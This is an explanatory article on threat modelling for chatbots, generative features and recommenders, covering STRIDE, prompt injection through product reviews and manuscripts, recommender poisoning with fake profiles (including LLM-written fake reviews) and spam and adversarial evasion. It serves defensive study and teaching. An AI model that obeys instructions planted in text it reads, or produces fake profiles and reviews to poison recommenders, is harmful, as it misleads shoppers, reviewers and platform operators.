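# Threat modelling for chatbots, generative features and recommender systems

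## Threat modelling and the AI features it now has to cover

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before software ships, what an attacker or an accident could do to it, and deciding how to respond. Developers usually work from a diagram of the system, because it is easier to change than finished code. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the system must protect, who might harm it, how, and what the team will do about it. Microsoft first wrote down a method in 1999 for operating systems, databases and office programs. Many applications now also contain a chatbot, a text generator, a recommender or a scoring model, and some threat modelling habits don't suit these features well.

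### The four questions

One example is an online shop that has no AI and lets customers review its products. A customer logs in, chooses a star rating, types a few sentences and submits the review. A program on the shop's server checks the login and stores the review in a database, and other shoppers see it on the product page. Moderators can delete any review.

Much of today's threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, who once ran the process at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that their wording matters to him.

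- "What are we working on?" A team that asks what it is "building" tends to reopen everything that already exists. "Working on" keeps attention on the part that is changing anyway, here the review form and not the checkout.
- "What can go wrong?" The question leaves out the word "threat", so that people without security training can answer it and nobody argues over definitions.
- "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The shop might limit how often one account can post (mitigate), drop photo uploads altogether (eliminate), put up with the odd rude review (accept) or buy insurance (transfer).
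- "Did we do a good job?" This covers both whether the team found and fixed real problems and whether the effort was worth repeating.

*What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, is a short statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, including Shostack. It changes the last question to refer to a "good enough" job. Shostack sees how this wording can help beginners, but thinks it distracts from the longer view because "enough" is hard to define.

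To answer the second question, a team needs some idea of what is worth protecting (its assets) and who might harm it (its adversaries). The shop's assets include customers' accounts and addresses, the reviews and the shop's ability to stay online. Its adversaries might be a seller who wants better ratings, a thief after personal details or a bored vandal. Some methods start from the assets and others from the attacker, while Microsoft's started from the software. Shostack's 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* explains that this was partly because the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, much as a security expert would be lost if told to think like a professional chef.

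Threat modelling that starts from the software involves drawing a diagram of it. A data-flow diagram uses four kinds of element to show how information moves through a system. Microsoft added a fifth mark, the trust boundary, to show where privileges change.

| Element | What it stands for | On the review form |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | People and systems outside the team's control | The customer and their browser |
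| Process | Running code | The program that accepts reviews |
| Data store | Data at rest | The review database, the account database, the log |
| Data flow | Information moving between the others | The submitted review, the finished product page |
| Trust boundary | A change of privilege | The line between the browser and the server |

The boundary between browser and server deserves the most attention. The form may refuse reviews longer than 2,000 characters, but the customer controls the browser and can bypass the form to send the server anything, so the server has to check the length again. Another boundary separates ordinary customers from the moderators' pages. Shostack reports that a typical Microsoft diagram had 10 to 150 elements, and that trust boundaries strongly influenced how detailed it had to be.

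### STRIDE, letter by letter

Once a team has a diagram, it can look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist of six types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Two Microsoft engineers, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), introduced it in *The threats to our products*. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, they wrote the article for the company's internal journal, and it was not public for more than a decade. They distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, and an attack is the act of exploiting that weakness. By 2008 Microsoft's engineers were going through their diagrams one element at a time, asking which of the six threats usually affect that kind of element.

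Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. An attacker who guesses a customer's password, or copies the cookie that keeps the customer logged in, can post reviews under that customer's name.

Tampering means changing data without permission. A request to edit a review includes the review's number. If the server's code never checks who owns the review, a seller can enter the number of a rival's five-star review and change its rating to one star. Attackers can also tamper with data through SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases, and a carelessly written program pastes the customer's text straight into a command. A review that contains fragments of SQL can then change what the database does.

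Repudiation means doing something and then being able to deny it. For example, a shop's moderator might take a bribe to delete bad reviews. If the shop keeps no log of deletions, or if moderators can edit the log, the shop cannot prove who deleted the reviews.

Information disclosure can happen on a page that looks harmless. The product page shows only a reviewer's first name, but the data the server sends to the browser also includes the reviewer's email address and order number, which any visitor with a little skill can read.

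Denial of service makes the system unusable, for instance when a script fills the storage by submitting a hundred thousand reviews with large photographs. Kohnfelder and Garg accepted that a team can often reasonably leave such threats unaddressed, provided it identifies them and gives its reasons.

Elevation of privilege means gaining rights one should not have. Suppose an attacker writes a small program into a review, and the shop puts the review into its pages unchanged. When a moderator opens the page, the moderator's browser runs the program, which can delete reviews with the moderator's rights. Engineers call this cross-site scripting. The shop can defend against it by converting special characters so that the browser displays them as text.

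The team then writes down each threat. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), provides a sentence pattern that names the source of the threat, what that source needs, what it can do, the result and the asset harmed. A threat to the review form could be written as "A seller with an ordinary account can change the review number in an edit request, which alters other people's ratings and damages the integrity of the reviews." AWS recommends at least one control that prevents each threat and one that detects it. In this example, checking that the user owns the review would prevent the threat, and an alert on repeated failed edits would detect it.

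STRIDE's six categories miss one familiar abuse of review forms. A customer who takes money for a glowing review uses their own account, changes only their own text and leaves a clear record. STRIDE catches breaches of the rules on who may do what, and a paid review breaches none of them. Shostack never presented the list as universal. It grew out of the kinds of fault for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it, which they did. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions variants for cars, industrial control systems and networked devices, and cites earlier research in which analysts using plain STRIDE missed threats and needed a good deal of time.

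### Four kinds of feature

A threat modeller most needs to know who writes an AI feature's inputs, what the feature learns from and where its output goes.

A conversational feature is a chatbot or assistant that takes free text or speech from a user and replies over several turns. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, called Rufus until May 2026, had more than 400 million users in twelve months, by the company's count in Constantin (2026), *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. The customer writes the question, but sellers and strangers write much of what goes into the answer. On a product page, the assistant draws on listing details, customer reviews and community questions and answers, as Amazon explained when it introduced the feature, and it also uses information from across the web. It runs on models from Anthropic and Amazon, including one that Amazon built on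 its own store's data, and Amazon has since added a memory of each customer's shopping. Besides showing replies on the customer's screen, the assistant can fill a cart, buy an item once the price falls to a set level, and order from other shops with the customer's stored address and credit card, according to Amazon.

A generative feature produces new content, such as text, code, images or audio. Amazon's listing tools write product titles and descriptions for sellers, who Amazon says need to supply only a few words, an image or a web address. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* describes a companion tool that proposes changes to existing listings based on shoppers' behaviour and lets sellers accept or decline them. PPC Land reports that independent sellers made more than 12 million listings with such tools in 2025. The output becomes a public product page, and the shopping assistant answers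 questions from product pages, so text from one model becomes input to another. A team that diagrams each feature separately would miss this connection.

A recommendation feature chooses or ranks items for a person, usually from records of what people did. The simplest kind uses a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Suppose Ana bought a tent, a stove and a lamp, Ben bought a tent and a stove, and Carla bought only a novel. Ben's row resembles Ana's far more than Carla's, so the recommender shows Ben the lamp. Larger systems estimate a probability for each product from many more signals, but they also assume that people who behaved alike will keep doing so. In a filing under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Amazon (2026) lists orders, page views, searches, returns, videos watched and books read among the data for its store's recommendations. It keeps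 the resulting profiles for up to 13 months. Customers create this data by shopping, so anyone who can open an account can add to the data that helps determine which products other people see.

A decision-support feature gives a score, label or advice that a person or process then acts on. One example is Radar, a fraud detector sold by the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes how a model compares signals about the payment, customer and device with patterns from past honest and fraudulent payments to produce a fraud score, after which the business approves, blocks or reviews the transaction. The payer, who may be a fraudster, supplies many of those signals. Radar allows payments of "elevated" risk by default, though on some plans a business can send them to a queue for human review, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. The harm from a wrong score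 therefore depends heavily on a setting outside the model.

Real products mix these types. Alexa for Shopping also recommends products, and a shop may use a language model to score reviews. A threat model therefore has to cover each function the product performs, whatever the product is called.

### How a language model reads its context

Conversational features and most text generators run on a language model, which continues a sequence of text and can therefore answer questions and follow instructions. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

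A model's context is everything it receives before it answers. When a shopper asks whether a blender crushes ice, the shop's program might gather the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the shopper's question, some stored facts about the shopper and five reviews fetched from the database. Fetching documents or records this way is called retrieval. The program joins these into one long sequence. It can put labels around the reviews, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make a model more likely to obey the developer than a sentence in a review, but cannot guarantee it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

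A shop's AI assistant might read one review that describes a blender as "quiet, and it crushes ice" and another that contains an instruction to praise this blender above all others. Both reach the model by the same path and in the same form. If the model follows the instruction, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, which means the model has treated text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data.

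### Where the old assumptions strain

Most of a threat model still applies when a product adds AI features. AWS points out that a language model is only one part of a larger system, and a stolen password does the same damage whether or not a shop has a chatbot. The difficulty is with three assumptions that engineers seldom needed to state.

The review form gives the same result for the same input until someone ships a new version. A language model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance. A recommender's results shift with each day's purchases, even when nobody has changed the code. A fraud model may always give the same payment the same score, but no engineer wrote the rule it follows, so reading the code will not reveal which payments it misjudges. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI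 systems* concludes that teams should rank threats by their impact and stop multiplying impact by likelihood, since a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Multiplying the two still seems sound if teams count likelihood per day or per year, as the harm accumulates, rather than per conversation. If each of Alexa for Shopping's 400 million customers asked one question, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 400 times.

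Teams have always accepted some risk. Microsoft contrasts AI with a traditional practice that supposedly assumed complete mitigation of every risk, but this is hard to reconcile with its own history, given what Kohnfelder and Garg wrote about denial of service in 1999. With a language model, however, the remaining risk is in the feature's main job of reading and responding to text.

Classic threat modelling also relies on keeping code apart from data. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are both failures to do so, and both have a dependable fix. In a parameterised query, for example, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the review text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they have no separate channel for data. He advises developers to limit what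 the system can do once someone has misled the model, and to drop the use if the remaining risk is intolerable. Recommenders and fraud models do not follow instructions in purchase records, but they learn from those records, so someone who can add enough of them can gradually change how the system behaves.

Finally, developers tend to treat output as safe when their own application wrote it. On the review form, they convert the special characters in a customer's text and leave the shop's own wording alone. A chatbot's reply looks like the shop's wording, but the model may have composed it from a stranger's review. Displaying the reply without converting its special characters can reintroduce cross-site scripting. *Output As Payload* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, describes threat models that cover what enters the model but omit the programs that display or execute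 what comes out. The remedy in a data-flow diagram is to draw a trust boundary on the model's outgoing side as well.

A system's output also reaches people, who may trust it too much. A shopper may believe a wrong answer because it appears under the shop's name, and a merchant may refuse an honest customer because a fraud score was high. Security engineers call this over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output without checking it as much as its error rate warrants. It doesn't require an attacker, but Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* includes it among the threats to model and advises teams whose systems support high-impact decisions to show users how uncertain an output is.

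## From 2002: fake users and fake clicks in recommender systems

Recommendations carry weight because they seem to reflect what other people liked. Early researchers usually tested a recommender by hiding some of people's ratings and checking how closely it predicted them, which treats every rating as an honest opinion. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, described an attack that exploits this assumption. In a longer study from 2004, O'Mahony and colleagues defined a recommender's robustness as its ability to cope with noisy ratings, including noise added on purpose. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, credit the group with showing that invented users can raise or lower a product's predicted rating.

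Researchers call this profile injection, or shilling, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. Like the paid reviews that STRIDE misses, it breaches no permissions, because the attacker only opens accounts and rates products.

### How fake users change a prediction

Matching customers by their past choices or ratings, as with Ana and Ben's camping gear, is called collaborative filtering. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, shows its weakness using the example of a small bookshop. Ratings run from 0 (strong dislike) to 1. Eve has written a book and wants the shop to recommend it to Alice, who has not rated it. The table gives Alice's ratings, those of the three real customers most like her, and those of two of the five fake customers that Eve creates.

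| Customer | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Book 5 | Eve's book | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | |
| Reader A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Reader B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Reader C | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

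Similarity here is a correlation. It is close to 1 when two people's ratings of the same books rise and fall together, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A simple recommender takes the three customers most similar to Alice and averages their ratings of Eve's book, giving more weight to greater similarity. Before the attack, these are Readers A, B and C:

(0.97 × 0.0 + 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.2) ÷ (0.97 + 0.87 + 0.33) ≈ 0.11

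The shop would not recommend the book. After the attack, the two fake customers displace Readers B and C:

(1.00 × 1.0 + 0.97 × 1.0 + 0.97 × 0.0) ÷ (1.00 + 0.97 + 0.97) ≈ 0.67

Alice now probably sees Eve's book among her recommendations. If the shop used only the most similar customer, the prediction would rise from 0.0 to 1.0.

Working systems refine this sum. Lam and Riedl's version used up to 20 neighbours, adjusted for some people rating more generously than others, and gave less weight to similarities based on only a few shared ratings. The last refinement makes attacks harder, because fake users must rate many items before they count as anyone's close neighbour.

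### Inside a fake profile

Eve knows Alice's exact ratings in this example, but most attackers have to guess. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the items in a fake profile into three groups. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, so it gets the highest or lowest possible rating. Selected items tie the fake user to a particular audience, for example through high ratings for bestsellers. Filler items make the profile look ordinary and give it something in common with real customers. The classic attacks differ mainly in how they choose and rate the selected and filler items.

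| Attack | Ratings for the other items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread |
| Average | Scattered around each item's own average | Every item's average, which many sites publish |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for popular items, random marks for filler | Which items are popular |
| Segmented | Top marks for items that one audience likes, low marks for filler | What that audience likes |

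Keeping a system's ratings secret offers limited protection. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew very little about the ratings.

### The MovieLens experiments

Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota group that runs MovieLens, a film recommender. They asked whether the damage depends on the algorithm, whether attacks affect recommendation lists differently from predicted ratings, whether an operator can detect an attack using the usual accuracy measures, and whether some items are easier to manipulate than others.

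Lam and Riedl used 999,799 one-to-five ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, who either promoted or demoted 22 chosen films and rated every other film by the random or the average method. They tried each attack on a user-user algorithm, which works like the bookshop's, and an item-item algorithm. The item-item algorithm looks for films that the same people rate alike, then predicts Alice's rating of a film from her ratings of similar ones. The table shows the effect of promoting the films with 100 fake users, about 1.3% of the number of real users. The list counts are calculated from the percentage changes that Lam and Riedl report.

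| Algorithm | Attack | Rise in predicted rating (points) | Chosen films in an average user's top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 before, about 10 after |
| User-user | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 before, about 11.5 after |
| Item-item | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 before, about 0.8 after |
| Item-item | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 before, about 0.5 after |

The algorithm made a large difference. Under the user-user method, about half of the 22 films reached the average user's top 40, compared with fewer than one under the item-item method. Burke and colleagues explain that an attacker can invent a whole user but can only add ratings to an item that real people have already rated. They also designed an attack on the item-item method, in which fake users always give top marks to the target and the books that the intended readers like, and vary their marks for other books. In the bookshop,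 this moved the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite from -0.78 to 0.77. Switching algorithms therefore protects an operator against known attacks, but attackers may design new ones to suit the new algorithm.

Against the item-item algorithm, random ratings barely moved the predictions, yet the chosen films appeared in top-40 lists more than three times as often. The average method moved predictions much further but had less effect on the lists. A team whose product shows a ranked list should therefore measure changes to the list. One attempt to demote films made them appear more often, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

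The attacks had little effect on measured accuracy, and none increased the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale. Some of the changes were still as large as differences that researchers treat as significant, so Lam and Riedl left the third question open. They also admitted that their fake users, who each rated thousands of films, would be easy to find by counting ratings per account.

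Films with few ratings gained the most from attacks on the user-user algorithm. New products are therefore easy targets, and their sellers have the most to gain. Lam and Riedl suggested starting new items with ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

### Fake clicks on live sites

Rating a film usually requires an account, but viewing a page often does not. Features such as "people who viewed this also viewed" learn from co-visitation, which is when the same person visits two items in one session. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) was the first systematic study of how to fake such visits.

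YouTube's method, as Google had earlier described it, scored two videos like this:

similarity = joint visits ÷ (visits to the first video × visits to the second)

The division stops very popular videos from appearing beside every other video, but it also helps an attacker. Suppose a popular video has 10,000 views, 400 of them from people who also watched a certain cookery lesson. An obscure video has 600 views and no connection with the lesson. If an attacker opens both the lesson and the obscure video 50 times, the obscure video has 650 views, of which 50, or 7.7%, are joint visits. The popular video's share is 4%, so the obscure video now ranks above it on the lesson's page. YouTube excluded videos with very few views, so an attacker promoting a video with no views would also have to reach that minimum.

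Yang and colleagues treated the choice of pages as an optimisation problem. For a fixed number of fake visits, they worked out which items the attacker should pair with the target, and how many visits each pair should get, so that the most people would see the target. They tested the solution on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, picking 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. After a week of estimating information that the sites did not publish, they used one server to open pages for three weeks. On YouTube and eBay, it made about 2,400 joint visits every 12 hours.

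On YouTube, a promoted video entered the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and over half of the attempts worked. Those other videos had more than 600,000 past views in total, but that total doesn't measure how many people later saw or clicked the planted recommendation. The average target entered the lists of more than 20 restaurants on Yelp and about 15 people on LinkedIn. Demotion was harder because the attacker cannot delete real visits and has to promote several rivals until they push the target off the list.

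These tests matter because they involved real sites and their defences. But they are old, and the team avoided videos with more than 10,000 views because it lacked the resources to attack them. Google's engineers had by then described a neural-network recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues left open whether the attack would work against it.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, took up the case of neural networks. They measured success by the hit ratio, the share of real users who find the target among their top recommendations. The attacker's problem is to choose the fake ratings that make the hit ratio as high as possible, subject to three limits:

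- there are at most *m* fake users
- each rates the target and at most *n* other items
- every rating is a whole number on the site's scale

Nobody can try every combination, because each trial would mean training the recommender again. Huang and colleagues instead trained a stand-in model and adjusted it to behave like a recommender that an attack had already corrupted. They used its predictions to pick filler items for one fake user at a time, adding each profile to the data before building the next.

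With fake users equal to 5% of real ones, the hit ratio for unpopular films in a small MovieLens dataset rose from zero to 2.06%, compared with 0.33% for the best earlier attack. On data from the music site Last.fm, the hit ratio rose more than fiftyfold, from 0.03% to 1.61%. The absolute effect was still small. The small MovieLens dataset has 943 users, so about 47 fake users placed a film in the recommendation lists of about 19 real people. These results assume that the attacker knows the recommender's design and data. The attack still worked when the attacker knew only 30% of the ratings. On a larger MovieLens dataset, it reached a hit ratio of 0.92%, compared with 0.99% under full knowledge.

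### Fewer and more convincing fake users

Five per cent of a large site's users is a very large number of accounts. Researchers have recently tried to reduce the number of fake users an attack needs or to make each one more persuasive.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that promotes a product through a second item. To promote a book with little appeal for the intended readers, for example, the attacker finds another book that is easier to recommend to them and has fake users interact with both. The recommender then links the two books, and the promoted one benefits from the other's appeal. On a platform with a million users, the usual 1% of fake users would mean 10,000 accounts, while the 0.05% in the paper's smallest test would mean 500.

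The tests covered books and art supplies from Amazon, games from Steam, and MovieLens films, with three recommendation algorithms. In the case most favourable to the attack, adding ten fake users to 21,965 book buyers raised the hit ratio in a group with similar tastes from zero to 1.14%. The attack targeted one of ten groups, so if that group was of average size, the book reached about 25 people. With five fake users, the hit ratio was 0.38%. An older attack scored zero in both cases. The size of the new attack's advantage is uncertain, because the paper's results for the older attack are inconsistent. For randomly chosen readers and ten fake users, one table gives its score as zero and another as 0.31%, with the same dataset and algorithm. Mao and colleagues also caution that they did not test the attack against a real platform's defences.

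Gu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play the fake customers. The model invents a person who would plausibly want the target product, decides which other products that person would buy, and rates and reviews them while keeping track of earlier choices. Its reviews of the other products mention qualities those products share with the target. If the attacker wants to sell a large screen, for example, a review of a games controller might stress how immersive the controller is. A recommender that uses review text may then connect the two products.

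The team added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones in three Amazon datasets, the largest with 3,441 people. Against a recommender that used only ratings, the language model's fake users put the target book in the top ten for 18.9% of users. A simple segmented attack reached 18.86%, and on pet supplies it beat the language model by 11.6% to 9.3%. The language model had a clearer lead against recommenders that also used reviews. On one of these, its hit ratio for books was 1.12%, compared with 0.74% for the best alternative. A language model can therefore help an attacker, but old, simple methods remain competitive where the recommender ignores text.

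Better-written fake reviews also seem to help attackers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write reviews to accompany fake ratings, after showing it examples of suitable reviews. With 3% fake users in a dataset of 1,429 buyers of musical instruments, the target item reached 25.7% of users of a modern graph-based recommender, compared with 18.6% for an earlier method with cruder reviews. Removing the examples cut the figure to 19.7%, which suggests that the quality of the text accounts for most of the gain.

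These percentages are not comparable across studies. The plain random attack reached 6% to 26% of users in the musical instruments data, depending on the algorithm, but only 0.7% in Huang and colleagues' larger film dataset, even though that study used a higher share of fake users. The size of the catalogue, the choice of target and the algorithm can matter more than the attack method. The studies show which methods work better under the same conditions, but they do not reliably estimate how many people an attacker would reach on a large commercial site.

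### Documented abuse outside the laboratory

Lam and Riedl list three early cases. Amazon found some abuse of its recommenders at least twice. eBay repeatedly dealt with members who bought good feedback from one another. In June 2001, Sony Pictures admitted promoting new films with quotations from critics who did not exist.

Yang, Li and colleagues name Sony, along with Amazon and eBay, as a company that has suffered attacks of this kind. But in Lam and Riedl's account, Sony was the deceiver, and it put the invented praise in its publicity rather than in a recommender's data. The case shows that a large company had a motive to fake opinions, but it does not show whether fake profiles work.

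Suspected shilling can also be hard to confirm. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films there. They searched the ratings for signs of it and found none, but noted that an operator might miss a subtle attack, so their search could not prove that the ratings were clean.

### Detection and the cost of accounts

One way to find fake users is to look for odd patterns in their ratings. Huang and colleagues trained a detector on such patterns and removed the accounts it flagged before training the recommender. It caught most fake users from older attacks but missed about 30% of those from their own attack. Gu and colleagues tested two detectors, which both did worst on the fake customers played by a language model. Those detectors looked at ratings, and the team did not test whether a defender could recognise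 the generated reviews. Yang, Li and colleagues judged their own fakes partly by using another language model to assess how natural the text was, which is weak evidence that the fakes would fool a platform's fraud team.

Mao and colleagues' tests show how attackers can adapt. One published detector scored no higher than 0.22 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector consistently rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones, so a defender who noticed could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78. A simpler detector, which looked for unusual pairs of items within a profile, scored 0.72 when every fake user had interacted with both linked books. When only 30% of them had, its score fell to 0.61, barely above its score for the older attack. The hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%, so the attacker had to give up some reach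 to avoid notice.

*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes an attack on recommenders that use personal details, such as age and occupation, as well as ratings. The method takes these details from real users and generates ratings to match, so the extra details do not necessarily expose a fake account.

Platforms can also make attacks more expensive. Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, proposed weighing what an attacker gains against the cost of inserting the ratings. By that standard, views are a poor signal because they cost little to fake. Yang, Gong and Cai disguised their server's location with a service that cost about $10 a month, but did not try to manipulate "people also purchased" lists because they would have had to buy the products. A shop that gives purchases more weight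 than clicks therefore makes attacks more expensive, although it learns more slowly about products that few people buy.

To limit fake clicks, a site can cap how many visits from one internet address count within a few minutes, or ask visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be difficult for software. None of the five sites in the 2017 tests did either for page views. CAPTCHAs slow an attack but don't stop it, because software can solve some of them and attackers can pay people to solve the rest. A site can also give more weight to registered users. eBay appeared to do this, so the researchers registered ten accounts by hand. A cap on how often each account could contribute to the same pair of items would have forced them to create many more.

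Public numbers such as view counts also help attackers work out how many fake visits it will take to overtake a rival. In a simulation with 100,000 items, Yang, Gong and Cai replaced exact counts with ranges 2,000 views wide, and the attack lost about 40% of its effect. Customers could still tell popular items from obscure ones. Hiding the counts entirely did not stop the attack, because the attacker could estimate popularity from the number of reviews.

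Once a platform has identified fake accounts, it can delete their ratings and retrain the recommender. Burke and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the operator can see that an item's recommendations look biased but cannot tell which profiles are responsible. They suggest the operator may then have to correct the bias in the recommendations and leave the profiles alone, because deleting the profile of every enthusiastic new customer would punish honest people and might hide a product that deserved its success.

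## From 2004: inputs crafted to change an automated score

Evasion alters an input so that a trained model scores or labels it wrongly, whereas fake profiles corrupt the data from which a recommender learns. Spammers used evasion before researchers had a theory for it, breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and padding messages with innocent ones. When engineers adjusted the filters, the spammers found new tricks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that standard learning methods assume the data does not respond to the classifier, and treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has costs and gains.

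### The cheapest change that crosses a threshold

A common type of filter gave every word a weight, positive if the word appeared mostly in spam and negative if it appeared mostly in legitimate mail. The filter added up the weights and blocked any message whose total exceeded a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 and a message contains "pills" (2.5), "free" (1.5) and "order" (0.6). The total is 4.6, so the spammer has to lower it by at least 1.6. Each edit also makes the advertisement less persuasive.

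| Edit | Fall in score | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell "pills" | 2.5 | 4 |
| Replace "free" with "no charge" | 1.5 | 2 |
| Add "meeting" | 1.0 | 1 |
| Add "Thursday" | 0.7 | 1 |
| Add "attached" | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding "meeting" and "Thursday" brings the score down to 2.9 at a cost of two sales, and no cheaper combination works. In general, the spammer looks for the edits with the lowest total cost, subject to one condition:

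total fall in score ≥ original score − threshold

The spammer then compares that cost with the profit from getting the message delivered. The edits are worthwhile if delivery would bring in ten sales, but not if it would bring in only one. A defence can therefore succeed by making evasion too expensive, even if it remains possible.

Dalvi and colleagues also worked out the best filter to use against such a spammer, and in their experiments it could do much better than an ordinary one. They assumed that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer knows every weight, which they conceded was unlikely.

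Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested attacks by people who did not know the filter's weights. They trained two types of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked better. With the best list for each filter, adding fewer than 150 of these words got half of the blocked spam through.

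An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. The attacker edits a message until a single word decides whether it is delivered or blocked, then adds dictionary words one at a time to the barely blocked version. Any word that gets the message delivered is worth reusing.

One of the two filters missed 31% less spam than the other, but it also had more extreme weights. Adding the word that most helped the spammer moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the score needed to reach the inbox, compared with 13% for the less accurate filter. A team that chooses a model by its accuracy on ordinary data may therefore choose one that is easier to fool. Retraining the filters often reduced the damage in preliminary tests.

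### From words to pixels and payments

An attacker can tell from the weights of a linear score which edits help most. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel of an image, but someone with a copy of the network can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would move the score. This list of effects is called the gradient. If 10,000 pixels each have an effect of 0.01 per unit of change, altering every pixel by 0.02 in the helpful direction moves the score by 2, and a person may not notice the difference. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces research on adversarial examples for neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues, and mentions later work on sounds that mislead speech transcription.

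The same reasoning applies to fraud and credit scores, although the attacker controls fewer of the inputs. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of a fraudster who learns that one huge transaction attracts attention, so makes several smaller ones instead. A loan applicant can overstate their income on a form but cannot easily edit a repayment record that a credit bureau holds. A threat model for a scoring feature should therefore list, for each input, who can change it and how much effort or money that would take.

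### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks.

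The researchers examined only pages that the detector found doubtful, so they would have missed any page that fooled it completely. They acknowledge that they cannot yet prove attackers never use gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a related problem with the literature's supposed real-world cases, in some of which academics attacked a production system without malice.

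Attackers prefer simple methods partly because they take less effort. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few test queries as possible. The teams that came first and third, with 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers also describe Facebook's spam defences, which have several layers and do not return an immediate result. An attacker has to get past every layer and learns little from each attempt.

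*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see their gradients and usually cannot query them. But keeping a model secret does not make it safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient attack in the laboratory and points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep whichever worked best. Teams should test the crude methods first, since these are the ones attackers are known to use.

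### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

Evasion is much easier when a language model scores the documents. An attacker can add an instruction to the document telling the model what score to give, without needing weights, gradients or test queries. This is called prompt injection, and anyone who submits a document can attempt it.

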